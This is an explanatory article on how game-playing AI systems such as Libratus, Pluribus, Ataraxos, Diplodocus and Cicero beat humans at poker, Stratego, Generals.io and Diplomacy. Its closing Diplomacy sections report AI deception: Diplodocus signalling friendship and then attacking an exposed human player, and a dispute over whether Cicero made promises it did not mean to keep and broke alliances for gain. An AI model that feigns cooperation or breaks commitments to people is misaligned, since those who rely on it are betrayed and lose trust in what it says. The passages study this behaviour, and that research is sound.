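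The algorithm plays this game against itself repeatedly. For each action, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the current mix of actions. In this total, the algorithm gives more weight to situations that the cards and the other player's choices make more likely. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to that regret. If no action has positive regret, it chooses among them all at random.

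In round 1, the players make every choice at random, with even odds. Betting a winning hand is worth $150 on average and checking it is worth $100, so from then on the bettor always bets winning hands. Bluffing with a losing hand breaks even. Half the bets are bluffs, so calling earns $50 on average.

In round 2, the caller therefore calls every bet, and each bluff loses $100. In round 3, the bettor stops bluffing, so every call loses $100. The caller folds three times in four in round 4 and always folds in rounds 5 and 6. Bluffs would now succeed every time, so in round 7 the bettor bluffs with two out of three losing hands.

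The play swings back and forth from round to round, but the average over all rounds settles. On average, the bettor bets every winning hand and half the losing ones, and the caller calls half the bets. This is the game's equilibrium. The caller faces two winning hands for every bluff, and calling loses $100 to each winning hand and gains $200 from the bluff, so the caller does equally well by calling or folding. A bluff wins $100 half the time and loses $100 half the time, so the bettor does equally well by bluffing or checking. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy always approaches an equilibrium.

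Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, far too many for this procedure. The designers of Claudico, Libratus and Pluribus therefore solved a smaller version of the game in advance. In that version, a bet of $101 counts as a bet of $100, and similar hands share one strategy. For the third betting round, Libratus's designers sorted 55 million card combinations into 2.5 million groups. Brown and Sandholm report that such grouping reduced the game to about 10<sup>12</sup> decision points. The algorithm also plays out sampled hands instead of the whole game each time, and it usually skips actions that have done very badly.

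Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy for the whole game the blueprint. Computing it for Libratus took about 6 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core working for an hour). Two years later, the Pluribus blueprint took 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

### What equilibrium play earns

Suppose the bettor in the small game follows the equilibrium strategy, betting two winning hands for every bluff, and the caller starts folding 60 percent of the time instead of 50. The bluffs earn more, but the winning hands earn less because the caller pays them off less often.

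| Caller folds | Average from a winner | Average from a bluff | Average per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | $150 | $0 | $100 |
| 60% of the time | $140 | $20 | $100 |

The bettor's average does not change at all, and the same is true if the caller always folds or never folds.

A bettor who noticed the extra folding could bluff with every losing hand. This would raise the average from $75 to $80 a hand, counting the hands where the equilibrium bettor checks. But if the caller then started calling every bet, the average would drop to $50. The equilibrium bettor gives up the extra $5 but averages $75 no matter how often a caller with a middling hand calls.

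An equilibrium strategy profits when its opponent chooses an action that does worse against it than the alternatives would. Suppose the caller sometimes has a hand so weak that it loses even to a bluff. Calling with that hand loses $100 every time, and an equilibrium strategy never does it. A human bettor who checks a winning hand against an equilibrium caller gives up $50 on average.

Real poker has many more possible hands, so a player who folds too often will usually lose money by folding some that were clearly worth a call. Extra folds cost nothing only with hands for which calling and folding are equally good.

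Humans may also lose money through their choice of bet size. In the small game, a bet of $1,000 into the $100 pot would earn the bettor about $95 a hand, compared with $75 for the pot-sized bet. The larger bet wins more when the caller loses, and it also lets the bettor bluff more often. Ganzfried writes that humans usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot, whereas Claudico sometimes bet 20,000 chips into a pot of 500. He suspects that even the best players use very large bets too rarely.

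Pluribus also went against conventional advice by often opening a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call, which it did far more than professionals do. Early in self-play it often entered pots by just matching the big blind, but like professionals, it came to avoid this except from the small blind, where half the money is already in.

These differences suggest where the edge may have come from, although the match scores alone cannot show how much each one contributed.

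### Solving the rest of the hand during play

A blueprint covers only some bet sizes, and this was Claudico's biggest weakness. When a professional bet an amount that wasn't in the blueprint, the program treated it as a nearby size that was. A bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500, for example, might count as a check one time in six. From then on, the program had the wrong figure for the pot.

In one hand, the poker program Claudico had put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, but it played as if it had put in only about 7,000. It folded an ace and a four to a bet. It needed only about a 25 percent chance of winning to justify a call, and it had about a 33 percent chance against the professional's pair of nines. Polk told Ganzfried that the fold would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size the program assumed.

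Libratus avoided most of these errors by computing a new strategy during the hand. From the third betting round onward, it solved the rest of the hand in finer detail, without grouping cards. Whenever the opponent bet an amount not in its plan, it solved the rest of the hand again with that exact amount included.

A chess program can analyse the current position without asking what would have happened in other positions, but in poker this approach can fail badly. In the small game above, imagine that a program recomputes only the caller's decision and assumes that the bettor bluffs with half the losing hands. Calling and folding are then equally good, so the program could settle on always folding. An opponent who discovers this can bluff with every losing hand and win $100 a hand instead of $75.

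Libratus's solver prevents this by giving the opponent a choice for each possible hand before play continues. The opponent can play on or accept a payment equal to what that hand was worth under the blueprint. The solver then looks for a strategy that makes playing on no better than the payment, whatever the opponent holds.

In the small game, the payments are $150 for a winner and $0 for a loser. If the caller folds more than half the time, playing on with a loser becomes profitable. If the caller calls more than half the time, playing on with a winner is worth more than $150. The caller can prevent both only by calling exactly half the time.

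Brown and Sandholm tested this in three smaller versions of poker where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The safeguarded method reduced it by a factor of at least four in all three. Solving without the safeguard worked better in one version, but in another it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/hand. They also removed one of the opponent's bet sizes from the program's plan. Rounding the missing size to a nearby one left exploitability at 1,465 mbb/hand, and solving again for the actual bet reduced it to 119.

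The finer detail also improves bluffing. If three of the shared cards are spades, a worthless hand with one small spade is a better bluff than one with none, because it leaves fewer spades for the opponent to have a flush. Claudico could solve the last betting round during play, but it grouped these two hands together, whereas Libratus treated them separately.

Most of Libratus's improvement over earlier programs came from computation during the hand. The clearest evidence is a set of matches against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. Libratus's blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb/hand, with a 95 percent margin of error of 15, so it was no better than Baby Tartanian8. With solving during play, Libratus won by 63 mbb/hand, with a margin of error of 28.

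DeepStack solved the situation afresh at every decision instead of using a blueprint, and it looked only a few actions ahead. Moravčík and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate what the positions beyond that point were worth, using about 11 million randomly generated poker situations that they had already solved. This reduced each decision to a problem with about 10 million decision points, which a single graphics card solved in under five seconds.

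### Overnight repairs

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus still played mostly from its blueprint and rounded bets to nearby sizes. The professionals looked for amounts that it handled badly. After each day's play, Libratus ranked their opening-round bet sizes by how often they had used each one and how far it was from a size in the blueprint. Overnight, a supercomputer worked out replies to the top three.

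Most of Libratus's repairs fixed weaknesses that any opponent could have exploited, and none depended on a model of how a particular professional played. Some were riskier because they relied on the opponent usually choosing the new bet size, and Libratus used those only when the opponent did.

The professionals also adapted, studying the program together throughout the match. Sandholm said they began to bet more aggressively early in the hand, probably to avoid the later rounds where Libratus was strongest. This made the opening rounds, where the repairs applied, more important. Brown and Sandholm's tests against Baby Tartanian8 did not include the repairs, so they do not show how much of the 147 mbb/hand came from the repairs.

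### Why Pluribus could win at a table of six

With six players, an equilibrium strategy can lose, and regret minimisation may not find an equilibrium. Over many rounds of self-play, the method is still guaranteed to do about as well on average as the best single strategy it could have stuck to throughout, and to eliminate actions that are always worse than some alternative. These guarantees don't ensure that the resulting strategy will beat five humans, who may play quite differently from copies of the program.

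Pluribus had some protection against unfamiliar opponents. With six players, solving to the end of the hand would have taken too long, so it searched only a limited distance ahead. It assumed that each player could then follow either the blueprint strategy or one of three variants, biased toward folding, calling or raising. A plan that worked against only one style of play would therefore do badly in its calculations. Before acting, Pluribus also calculated what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets would not reveal its actual cards.

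Poker itself probably helped too. Players usually fold early, so many of the larger pots come down to two people, which is close to the situation where equilibrium play does have a guarantee. The rules also forbid players from teaming up. In the experiment with five professionals, the players used aliases and did not know who else was taking part, which made it difficult to cooperate against the program. The copies of Pluribus that faced Elias and Ferguson could not deliberately team up against them either, because the copies had no information about which player was human.

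### Language models at poker

Researchers have recently started to test general-purpose language models, which are not built around an equilibrium strategy. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) has them play heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a proprietary program that has beaten Slumbot and that the paper treats as a superhuman standard. The results appear on a public leaderboard.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) uses two simpler games, limit hold'em and Leduc hold'em, a research game in which each player has one private card. The opponents are programs trained by self-play, some with versions of regret minimisation. The study also looks at models that can use outside tools. A model that consults a poker solver could score very well without being able to work out the strategy itself.

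*PokerSkill* (2026) reports that language models can play expert-level poker without training or solvers. Expert level is a lower standard than the one Libratus met against specialists. Showing that a language model had met that higher standard would take either a very long match or a good method of correcting for luck. If luck affected results as much as it did in DeepStack's match, the raw chip count from 10,000 heads-up hands would have a standard error of about 240 mbb/hand, well above Libratus's edge.

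## Why do long games such as Stratego end so one-sidedly?

A professional could play a thousand hands of poker against Libratus and still have a fair chance of finishing ahead, but in Stratego the gap between program and human shows within a few games. Ataraxos, built by Sokota and colleagues, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, an effective win rate of 85 percent if each draw counts as half a win.

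Top Stratego players do not beat each other by margins this large. *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's archive of the 20 games, cites Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, who says that margins at the top are very small because nobody can play without taking risks. Luck is unlikely to explain the result. Against an equal opponent, a player would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 attempts. That figure assumes the games were independent, but Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that they were not, because Niemeijer changed his play as he went along.

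Stratego games often last hundreds of moves, so even a small edge in skill has time to outweigh luck. Leads can also grow during a game, though this sometimes lets a weaker player win after a lucky start.

### From DeepNash to Ataraxos

DeepNash had a similar win rate three years earlier. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) reports that it won 42 of 50 ranked games (84 percent) on the online platform Gravon and placed third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings.

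DeepNash's opponents were much weaker, though. According to Sokota and colleagues, most strong players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also did not know that they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it, including Niemeijer, beat it. At the 2025 championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 such games. Different people played in the two years, so the comparison is rough. The two programs have never played each other because, as DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues, DeepNash's code no longer works.

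A win rate depends on the opponent's mistakes as much as on the program's skill. DeepMind (2022) notes that a perfect player would only break even against an equally perfect opponent. But the margins between top humans may be thin because their mistakes hurt them about equally, so thin margins aren't evidence that they play nearly perfectly.

Libratus's method for solving the rest of a poker hand does not work in Stratego, because it has to consider everything the opponent might hold, and Stratego has far too many possible hidden arrangements. Gabriele Farina, who helped design Ataraxos, makes the same point in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026).

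DeepNash used no search and relied on self-play. Self-play in games like Stratego tends to cycle through strategies, a problem regret minimisation solves by averaging the strategies from all rounds. But a neural network does not store a separate strategy for each situation, so that average either takes a lot of computing resources to keep or is hard to approximate.

Perolat and colleagues instead penalised each player for straying from a reference strategy. In their example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose with even odds, but the first reference strategy for both is to show heads 99.9 percent of the time. With the penalty, play stops circling and settles with the player who wants a match showing heads about 90 percent of the time and the other about 26 percent. These become the new reference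 strategies, and the process repeats. Each repetition provably brings the players closer to even odds.

Ataraxos uses a related method, with a penalty that pulls its moves toward random play. Early in training, the penalty is strong and the program changes its strategy in large steps, and both shrink as training continues. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became too predictable, which often made it easy to exploit and less able to learn.

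Sokota and colleagues estimate that training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 in total at 2025 prices, compared with $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. The DeepNash figure relies partly on one designer's memory of how long training took. Ataraxos learned from about 163 million games against itself, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash. This took a week on 16 graphics chips (Nvidia H100s), and training a further network took four days on four chips. A very fast simulator reduced the cost, and Ataraxos also learned more from each game. It trained only on the moves that were much better or worse than expected, at most a quarter of the total, which made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and also improved its play.

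### How Ataraxos chooses a move

One neural network arranges the 40 pieces at the start, and another proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. A third, the belief network, predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues trained it on games that the finished program played against itself, using the pieces' true identities as the correct answers. It can generate any number of plausible arrangements based on the opponent's moves so far, and it generates likelier ones more often.

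Suppose Ataraxos has 20 legal moves. It draws about 50 arrangements from the belief network and tries each move in each arrangement, which makes about 1,000 simulations. Each simulation runs for 40 moves, with the move network playing both sides. For each legal move, the program then averages its estimates of the final positions.

The AI shifts its original probabilities toward the moves that did well, then picks a move at random using the new probabilities. This makes its play harder to predict than if it always chose the move with the best average. The whole procedure takes about 1.26 seconds per move on one chip, faster than humans play.

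In tests by Sokota and colleagues, search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. The rating reached only 2,148 when the belief model assumed the opponent had been playing at random, so good guesses about the hidden pieces accounted for more than half of the improvement. Removing the pull toward the original probabilities lowered the rating to 1,733, far below the 2,095 without search, because the search found moves that worked only against the quirks of its simulated opponent.

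Fog of War chess poses a similar problem. Its pieces start in the usual places, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can reach. Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm's program Obscuro (2025) plays it at a superhuman level with a different kind of search, which limits how far it follows chains of what each player thinks the other knows. Ataraxos's search adjusts its strategy only once, so extra computing time eventually stops helping. Sokota and colleagues suggest that Zhang and Sandholm's approach might get around that limit.

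A single mistake can also decide a game of Fog of War chess faster than a game of Stratego. A Fog of War chess player who fails to see an attacking piece can lose the king, and the game, on the next move, while a Stratego player usually loses one piece at a time.

### Pieces, secrets and risks

Most Stratego pieces have a numbered rank, from 2 (the Scout) to 10. When two pieces battle, the higher rank wins, and pieces of equal rank remove each other. Even trades therefore help whoever is ahead. Suppose one side has ten pieces and the other has eight, all of the same rank. The larger side starts with a quarter more pieces than the smaller, but after five even trades it has five against three, or two thirds more.

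Information can be worth as much as pieces. In one of the Gravon games that Perolat and colleagues describe, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but its opponent had revealed five high-ranking pieces, including the 10 and the 9. The opponent knew none of DeepNash's remaining pieces, and only two of them had moved. DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent, and it won. A revealed piece stays known until it is captured, so revealing one puts a player at a disadvantage for many later moves.

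In another game, DeepNash assigned zero probability to capturing a 6 with its 9. The capture would have won a piece but revealed the 9 to the opponent. Perolat and colleagues think DeepNash avoided the move to keep the 9 hidden, although its output doesn't include reasons.

Hidden pieces also make bluffs possible. DeepNash once chased an opponent's 8 with a Scout, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy, a weak piece that can beat the 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy. No other piece can do this, so losing the Spy makes the opposing 10 safer for the rest of the game. In another game, DeepNash moved its 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent lost an 8 by attacking it.

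Players who faced Ataraxos noticed many such choices. They told Sokota and colleagues that its setups were less predictable than humans' and that its moves revealed little about its pieces. It often put strong pieces near the front and the flag in a back corner, which humans consider hard to defend. It kept its Scouts until late in the game. It rarely used certain popular bluffs but tried others that humans consider far too risky.

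They also found Ataraxos better than humans at turning good positions into wins, and bad ones into wins or draws. When it was behind, it stalled and harassed its opponent, which some players thought rude. Early in a game, it would accept a draw if playing on was more likely to lose than win, as it did in game 11 against Niemeijer. An attack that wins 40 percent of the time and otherwise loses is worth 0.4 of a win, less than the 0.5 for a draw. It drew four of 20 games, which helped keep its losses to one. Ataraxos draws against itself far more often than humans draw against each other, so better play on both sides may make Stratego less one-sided.

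Some opponents felt that Ataraxos was uncannily lucky, as it always seemed to have the right piece in the right place. A player with a small edge in hundreds of decisions might well look lucky, because no single decision explains the result.

A lucky start can also grow into a win. DeepNash won 97.9 percent of 800 games against Celsius1.1, a much weaker program. In most of the games DeepNash lost, Celsius1.1 had attacked early with a high-ranking piece and captured enough to take a large lead. This strategy usually fails, but when it works, the weaker side can hold on to win.

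### A shorter version of the game

Barrage Stratego has eight pieces a side instead of 40, and its games are usually shorter. Sokota and colleagues trained a version of Ataraxos for it and arranged four series of 50 games against leading players.

| Opponent | Program | Won | Lost | Drawn | Effective win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked 4th | without search | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
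| Sébastien Crot, ranked 3rd | without search | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | without search | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | with search | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |

The full program scored 67 percent against the same champion in the short game and 85 percent in the long one. If the program had the same edge on every decision in both games, and being ahead did not make it easier to get further ahead, the long game would need five or six times as many decisions to produce this difference.

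Stratego has five times as many pieces as Barrage, so it is plausible that its length favours the better player. The results fit this idea, but the evidence is weak and doesn't establish how large the effect is. The two win rates differ by only about two standard errors. Barrage also requires more risk-taking, and the program searched only 10 moves ahead instead of 40. Niemeijer was probably helped in the second series by the 50 games he had already played against the version without search, which used the same setups and a similar style.

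### When captured land produces armies

In the online strategy game Generals.io, the rules make advantages compound. Two players start from hidden bases, called generals, on a random map, and each sees only the cells next to their own territory. When opposing armies meet, they cancel one for one, and whoever captures the other's general wins.

Every 50 turns, each ordinary cell a player owns produces one unit. An army leaves one unit behind on every cell it takes, and the new cell replaces that unit at the next round of production. Suppose one player has 25 cells and the other has 20. The leader receives five more units than the other player and can use them to take about five more empty cells before the next round, so the lead grows from five cells to ten. The lead can't keep growing this way for long, because each player makes only one move per turn, and so can't take more than 50 cells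 between rounds, and because the empty land runs out.

Neutral castles take longer to produce a gain. Capturing one uses up 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces one unit every other turn, so the player needs 80 to 100 turns to recover them. Until then, the player has a smaller army than an opponent who did not capture one, and an opponent who notices can attack.

Straka and colleagues trained their agent entirely by self-play for a week on four graphics chips, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. They gave it no separate belief network, but part of its main network seems to track the hidden general. After the two sides had met but before either general was visible, one component's strongest attention fell on or next to the right area on 79 percent of turns, compared with 12 percent expected from guessing.

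Over two months on the public ladder, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5 percent, and came first in all ten weekly rankings. Its win rate rose slowly as its opponents got weaker, from 70 percent against people rated 100 or above to 80 percent against those in the 90s and 88 percent against those below 80. It went 189–67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, a win rate of 74 percent.

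The superhuman Generals.io agent still loses about a quarter of its games to the best human, and one in nine to fairly ordinary players. Its self-play games last about 730 turns on average, long enough for luck to even out if gains did not compound. But when a lead helps a player gain more, early luck grows too. A good starting position, or an army sent by chance toward the enemy general, may therefore decide a game before the agent's better play can make up for it. Straka and colleagues did not test this explanation, and some opponents may also just have found weaknesses in the agent.

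### From one game to a series

Each new game of Generals.io starts level, so playing more games reduces the effect of luck even where longer games would not.

The first player to win five games wins a best-of-nine series. If the games are independent, a player's chance of winning the series equals the chance of winning at least five games if all nine were played. A player with a 74 percent chance of winning each game therefore has a 94 percent chance of winning the series.

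| Chance of winning one game | Best of three | Best of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 62% |
| 64% | 70% | 81% |
| 74% | 83% | 94% |
| 85% | 94% | 99% |

The agent's 64 percent record against the other leading human, who plays as shimatetsu, would give it an 81 percent chance of winning a best-of-nine series. These figures are uncertain because luck affected the game results and because the calculation assumes that the human does not improve between games. For the 256 games against Mithraaaa, the 95 percent range for the agent's true win rate is about 68 to 79 percent, which gives it an 87 to 98 percent chance of winning the series.

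Small advantages in each game add up in the same way, but much more slowly. A player who wins 55 percent of games against each rival will lose many short matches but will probably rank above them over several years. Niemeijer's 15 Dutch championships are compatible with a narrow advantage in each game.

### What one move is worth

Poker researchers can state an edge per hand, but neither Sokota and colleagues nor Straka and colleagues report an equivalent figure per move. It can't be calculated from the final scores alone.

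Suppose a Stratego player makes 200 equally important decisions per game, and gains add up without compounding. An edge of about 0.07 standard deviations per decision, which means coming out ahead on just 53 percent of decisions, would then produce an 85 percent win rate. If leads instead grew by 5 percent with every decision, the same win rate would require an edge of about 0.16 standard deviations, or coming out ahead on 56 percent of decisions. A few serious mistakes by the human in each game could also produce that win rate, even if the two players were almost equal on the other moves.

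The ratio between two edges is easier to estimate because it does not depend on the number of decisions. Roelofs gives no figure for the small margins between top humans, but suppose the better of two such players wins 55 percent of the time. If luck affects both kinds of match equally, Ataraxos's edge over Niemeijer is about eight times the edge between those two humans. That would put Ataraxos well beyond the human range, although its edge on any one move might still be tiny.

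Sokota and colleagues plotted the program's estimated chance of winning throughout each of the 20 games. The human's chances can drop after a bad decision or after a reasonable attack on a piece that turns out to be strong, so the curves reflect both skill and luck. A correction like the one used in poker could remove the effect of luck in Ataraxos's random choices, but not in Niemeijer's.

Researchers could also use Ataraxos to grade each human move, as chess players use engines to find their errors. But the program estimates a move's value as if both sides would play like Ataraxos from then on, so it might grade a bluff that works well against people as a mistake.

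## Does the edge survive when rivals can talk and form alliances?

A Stratego player losing to Ataraxos has to recover alone, but a Diplomacy player losing to the leader can ask five others for help. Diplomacy puts seven powers on a map of Europe before the First World War. Its rules help a leader grow, but they also give everyone else a reason to stop that leader.

### How leads grow and how rivals stop them

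Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the rules of Diplomacy in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each. Every game year has a spring and an autumn turn, in which players talk privately and then give orders simultaneously. In winter, players with more centres than units can build units, and those with fewer must disband the excess.

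In Diplomacy, all units are equally strong, so a unit that attacks a defended province alone fails, 1 against 1. If a second unit supports the attack, it succeeds, 2 to 1. The supporting unit can belong to another power, which is why players negotiate, but nothing obliges them to keep their promises.

Leads compound in Diplomacy because each captured centre supports another unit. If two neighbours have five centres each and one takes a centre from the other, it has six units against four after the winter, and another capture makes it seven against three. But a power with 12 centres faces rivals who can hold up to 22 between them, and even at 17, one short of victory, its rivals can together have as many units as it does. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues report that experienced players often draw because they coordinate to keep anyone from reaching 18. A lead therefore makes further captures easier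 but also gives rivals a reason to unite against the leader, and the players' alliances decide which effect is stronger.

If nobody wins before a time limit, tournaments often divide the score in proportion to the square of the number of centres each player holds. A player with ten centres gets 51 percent if the other six players have four each. The average share is one seventh, or about 14 percent.

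### Playing without words

Researchers at Meta first worked on a version of Diplomacy where players can't talk. Players can still signal, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit that needs no help.

Self-play, which produced the strong poker and Stratego programs, works badly for seven-player Diplomacy with humans. An earlier program called DORA learned entirely from games against itself. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but against six humans its average score was 13 percent, slightly less than an equal share. Copies of a program can settle on many different conventions about whom to trust and when to retaliate, and people use only some of them. One expert who reviewed DORA's games noticed that it attacked too many players at once, without accounting for how this would turn them against it.

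Its successor, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying from human play. DeepNash's training in Stratego had a similar penalty, though its reference strategy came from the program itself. For Diplodocus, the reference was a neural network that imitated people's moves. If h(a) is the probability that the imitator gives to action a, and v(a) is the expected final score after that action, the penalised strategy chooses a with a probability proportional to

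h(a) × e<sup>v(a)/λ</sup>.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people in some position attack 10 percent of the time and otherwise hold, but attacking would raise the expected score by 2 percentage points. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives a 12 percent chance of attacking. At 0.01 the chance is 45 percent, and at 0.0001 it is almost 100 percent. Diplodocus used values from 0.0001 to 0.1 to predict the other players and, after the opening turn, used 0.0001 to choose its own moves. It therefore expected its rivals to play roughly like people while it looked for the best reply.

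Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tested four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. In each game, one program played against six people, who knew a program was playing but not which power it controlled. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27 and 26 percent over 50 games each, and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

The standard error on each average was 4 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points per game. Diplodocus's edge over an average participant was nearly half a standard deviation per game, far larger relative to luck than Libratus's edge per hand. But one person averaged 22 percent over 57 games, only about one standard error below Diplodocus's 27 percent. Reliably telling two such players apart would take around 250 games each. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues therefore say that their results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than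 the best humans.

Diplodocus could betray a human player even when the two could not exchange messages. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's later program. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian centre, which players normally take as an act of war, then repeatedly supported Austrian units that did not need it. Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship, began cooperating and left some positions exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

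### Cicero joins planning to a language model

Meta's next program, Cicero, played the full game and negotiated in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it linked its words to its moves. The researchers further trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. They labelled each message with the moves the sender and recipient seemed likely to make if the conversation stopped there, so the model learned to write messages that fitted a given plan.

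During a game, Cicero first predicted every player's moves from the board and its own conversations, using the same penalised planning as Diplodocus. It then chose its own best move. For each player it was talking to, it also chose the move that would help Cicero most from those the player might plausibly make. The language model wrote candidate messages to fit both moves, and filters removed nonsense, messages that contradicted the plan and messages that would hurt Cicero's position. Cicero repeated the planning whenever it sent or received a message.

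In one test position, Cicero played France and was fighting England, though both would have done better to stop. Cicero proposed a truce, and its next move depended on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85 percent chance that England would retreat and pulled back its own fleet. When England was hostile, Cicero estimated about a 90 percent chance of an attack and kept its armies on the coast. When England agreed but also asked it to vacate two provinces, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies in place, because moving them would have left it too vulnerable.

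Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiation turns. It averaged 25.8 percent of the score, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

These results show that Cicero played as well as a strong human, but they don't prove it was superhuman. One regular player ranked higher, and the fast league did not match it against the world's best players. If luck affected Cicero's scores as much as it affected those of Diplodocus, the standard error of Cicero's average was over 4 points. That is small enough to show that Cicero was better than a typical opponent, but too large to tell it apart from the strongest ones. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues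 claim only human-level performance.

Cicero's lead also stayed limited within each game. An outright win counts as 100 percent, so an average score of 25.8 percent means it won at most ten of the 40 games outright. Two likely reasons are that its rivals resisted it and that the games stopped after eight game years.

### What Cicero's messages were worth

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* whether Cicero won by negotiating well or by moving well. They ran 24 games, with over 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The human players knew they would face a program. They marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and noted which incoming messages they believed.

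Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. With equal players, Cicero would win 20 or more games in only about one in a hundred such studies. It also averaged more centres than the humans did with each of the seven powers. The gap was small for Italy, at 4.1 centres against 3.9, and large for Austria, at 7.9 against 1.0.

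To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their intended moves before any talking began, and took Cicero's from its planner. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. They also used software to find messages in which a player committed to a move they then didn't make.

| Sender and recipient | Messages the sender marked as lies | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
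|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2.0% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5.3% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | – | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | – | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people, and they broke more commitments. The figures for commitments are shaky because about half of the cases the software flagged were false alarms. The software did better on persuasion, where about four in five of the cases it flagged were correct.

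People also lied to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. They became good at recognising it, with their score rising from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, where 1 means finding every copy with no false accusations. Wongkamjan and colleagues did not compare how often people lied before and after they recognised a program, so recognition may not explain the extra lies. Recognising a program also did not make people good at judging honesty. They thought 14 percent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7 percent of messages from humans, and caught only five of the 45 lies that humans told each other.

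Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Some of the talking copies used ordinary English, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best of these settings added about 0.2 centres, with a 95 percent range from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said of Cicero's talk, "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing." That is hard to reconcile with Meta's own tests, in which experts judged 93 percent of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan.

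Most of Cicero's edge therefore probably came from predicting moves and choosing good ones. It beat people who distrusted it, lied to it and persuaded each other more easily than it persuaded them. Diplodocus also reached a similar average score without exchanging messages, although against different players and under different rules.

The 180 games don't show that Cicero could have beaten people without talking, because they had no human players and copies of Cicero are hard to persuade. A person who gets no reply from a neighbour may well attack, so even dull messages could have helped if they prevented an attack. A direct test would put a silent Cicero and a talking one against people who can talk to each other.

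Human players who negotiate more tend to do better. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in a large set of online games. All eight were more common among players who gained centres that game year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation with gains (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers with the same number of centres. The talk may not have caused the gains, since a player with a promising attack also has more to discuss.

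### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues write that their planning system made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. Park and colleagues, who study deception by AI systems, dispute this. Cross (2026) makes the strongest accusation in a short news article, *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, which says that Cicero made promises it never meant to keep and broke alliances when this helped it most.

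Cicero based its messages about the current turn on the moves it planned at that moment. But the plan could change a minute later, and nothing required Cicero to tell the other player. When it chose its orders, it added only a small bonus for moves that fitted the conversation. If the conversation made a promised move 99 times as likely as a betrayal, the bonus under the published formula would be worth about 1.4 percentage points of the final score, and Cicero would break the promise for any larger gain. It did not calculate how its messages would affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game.

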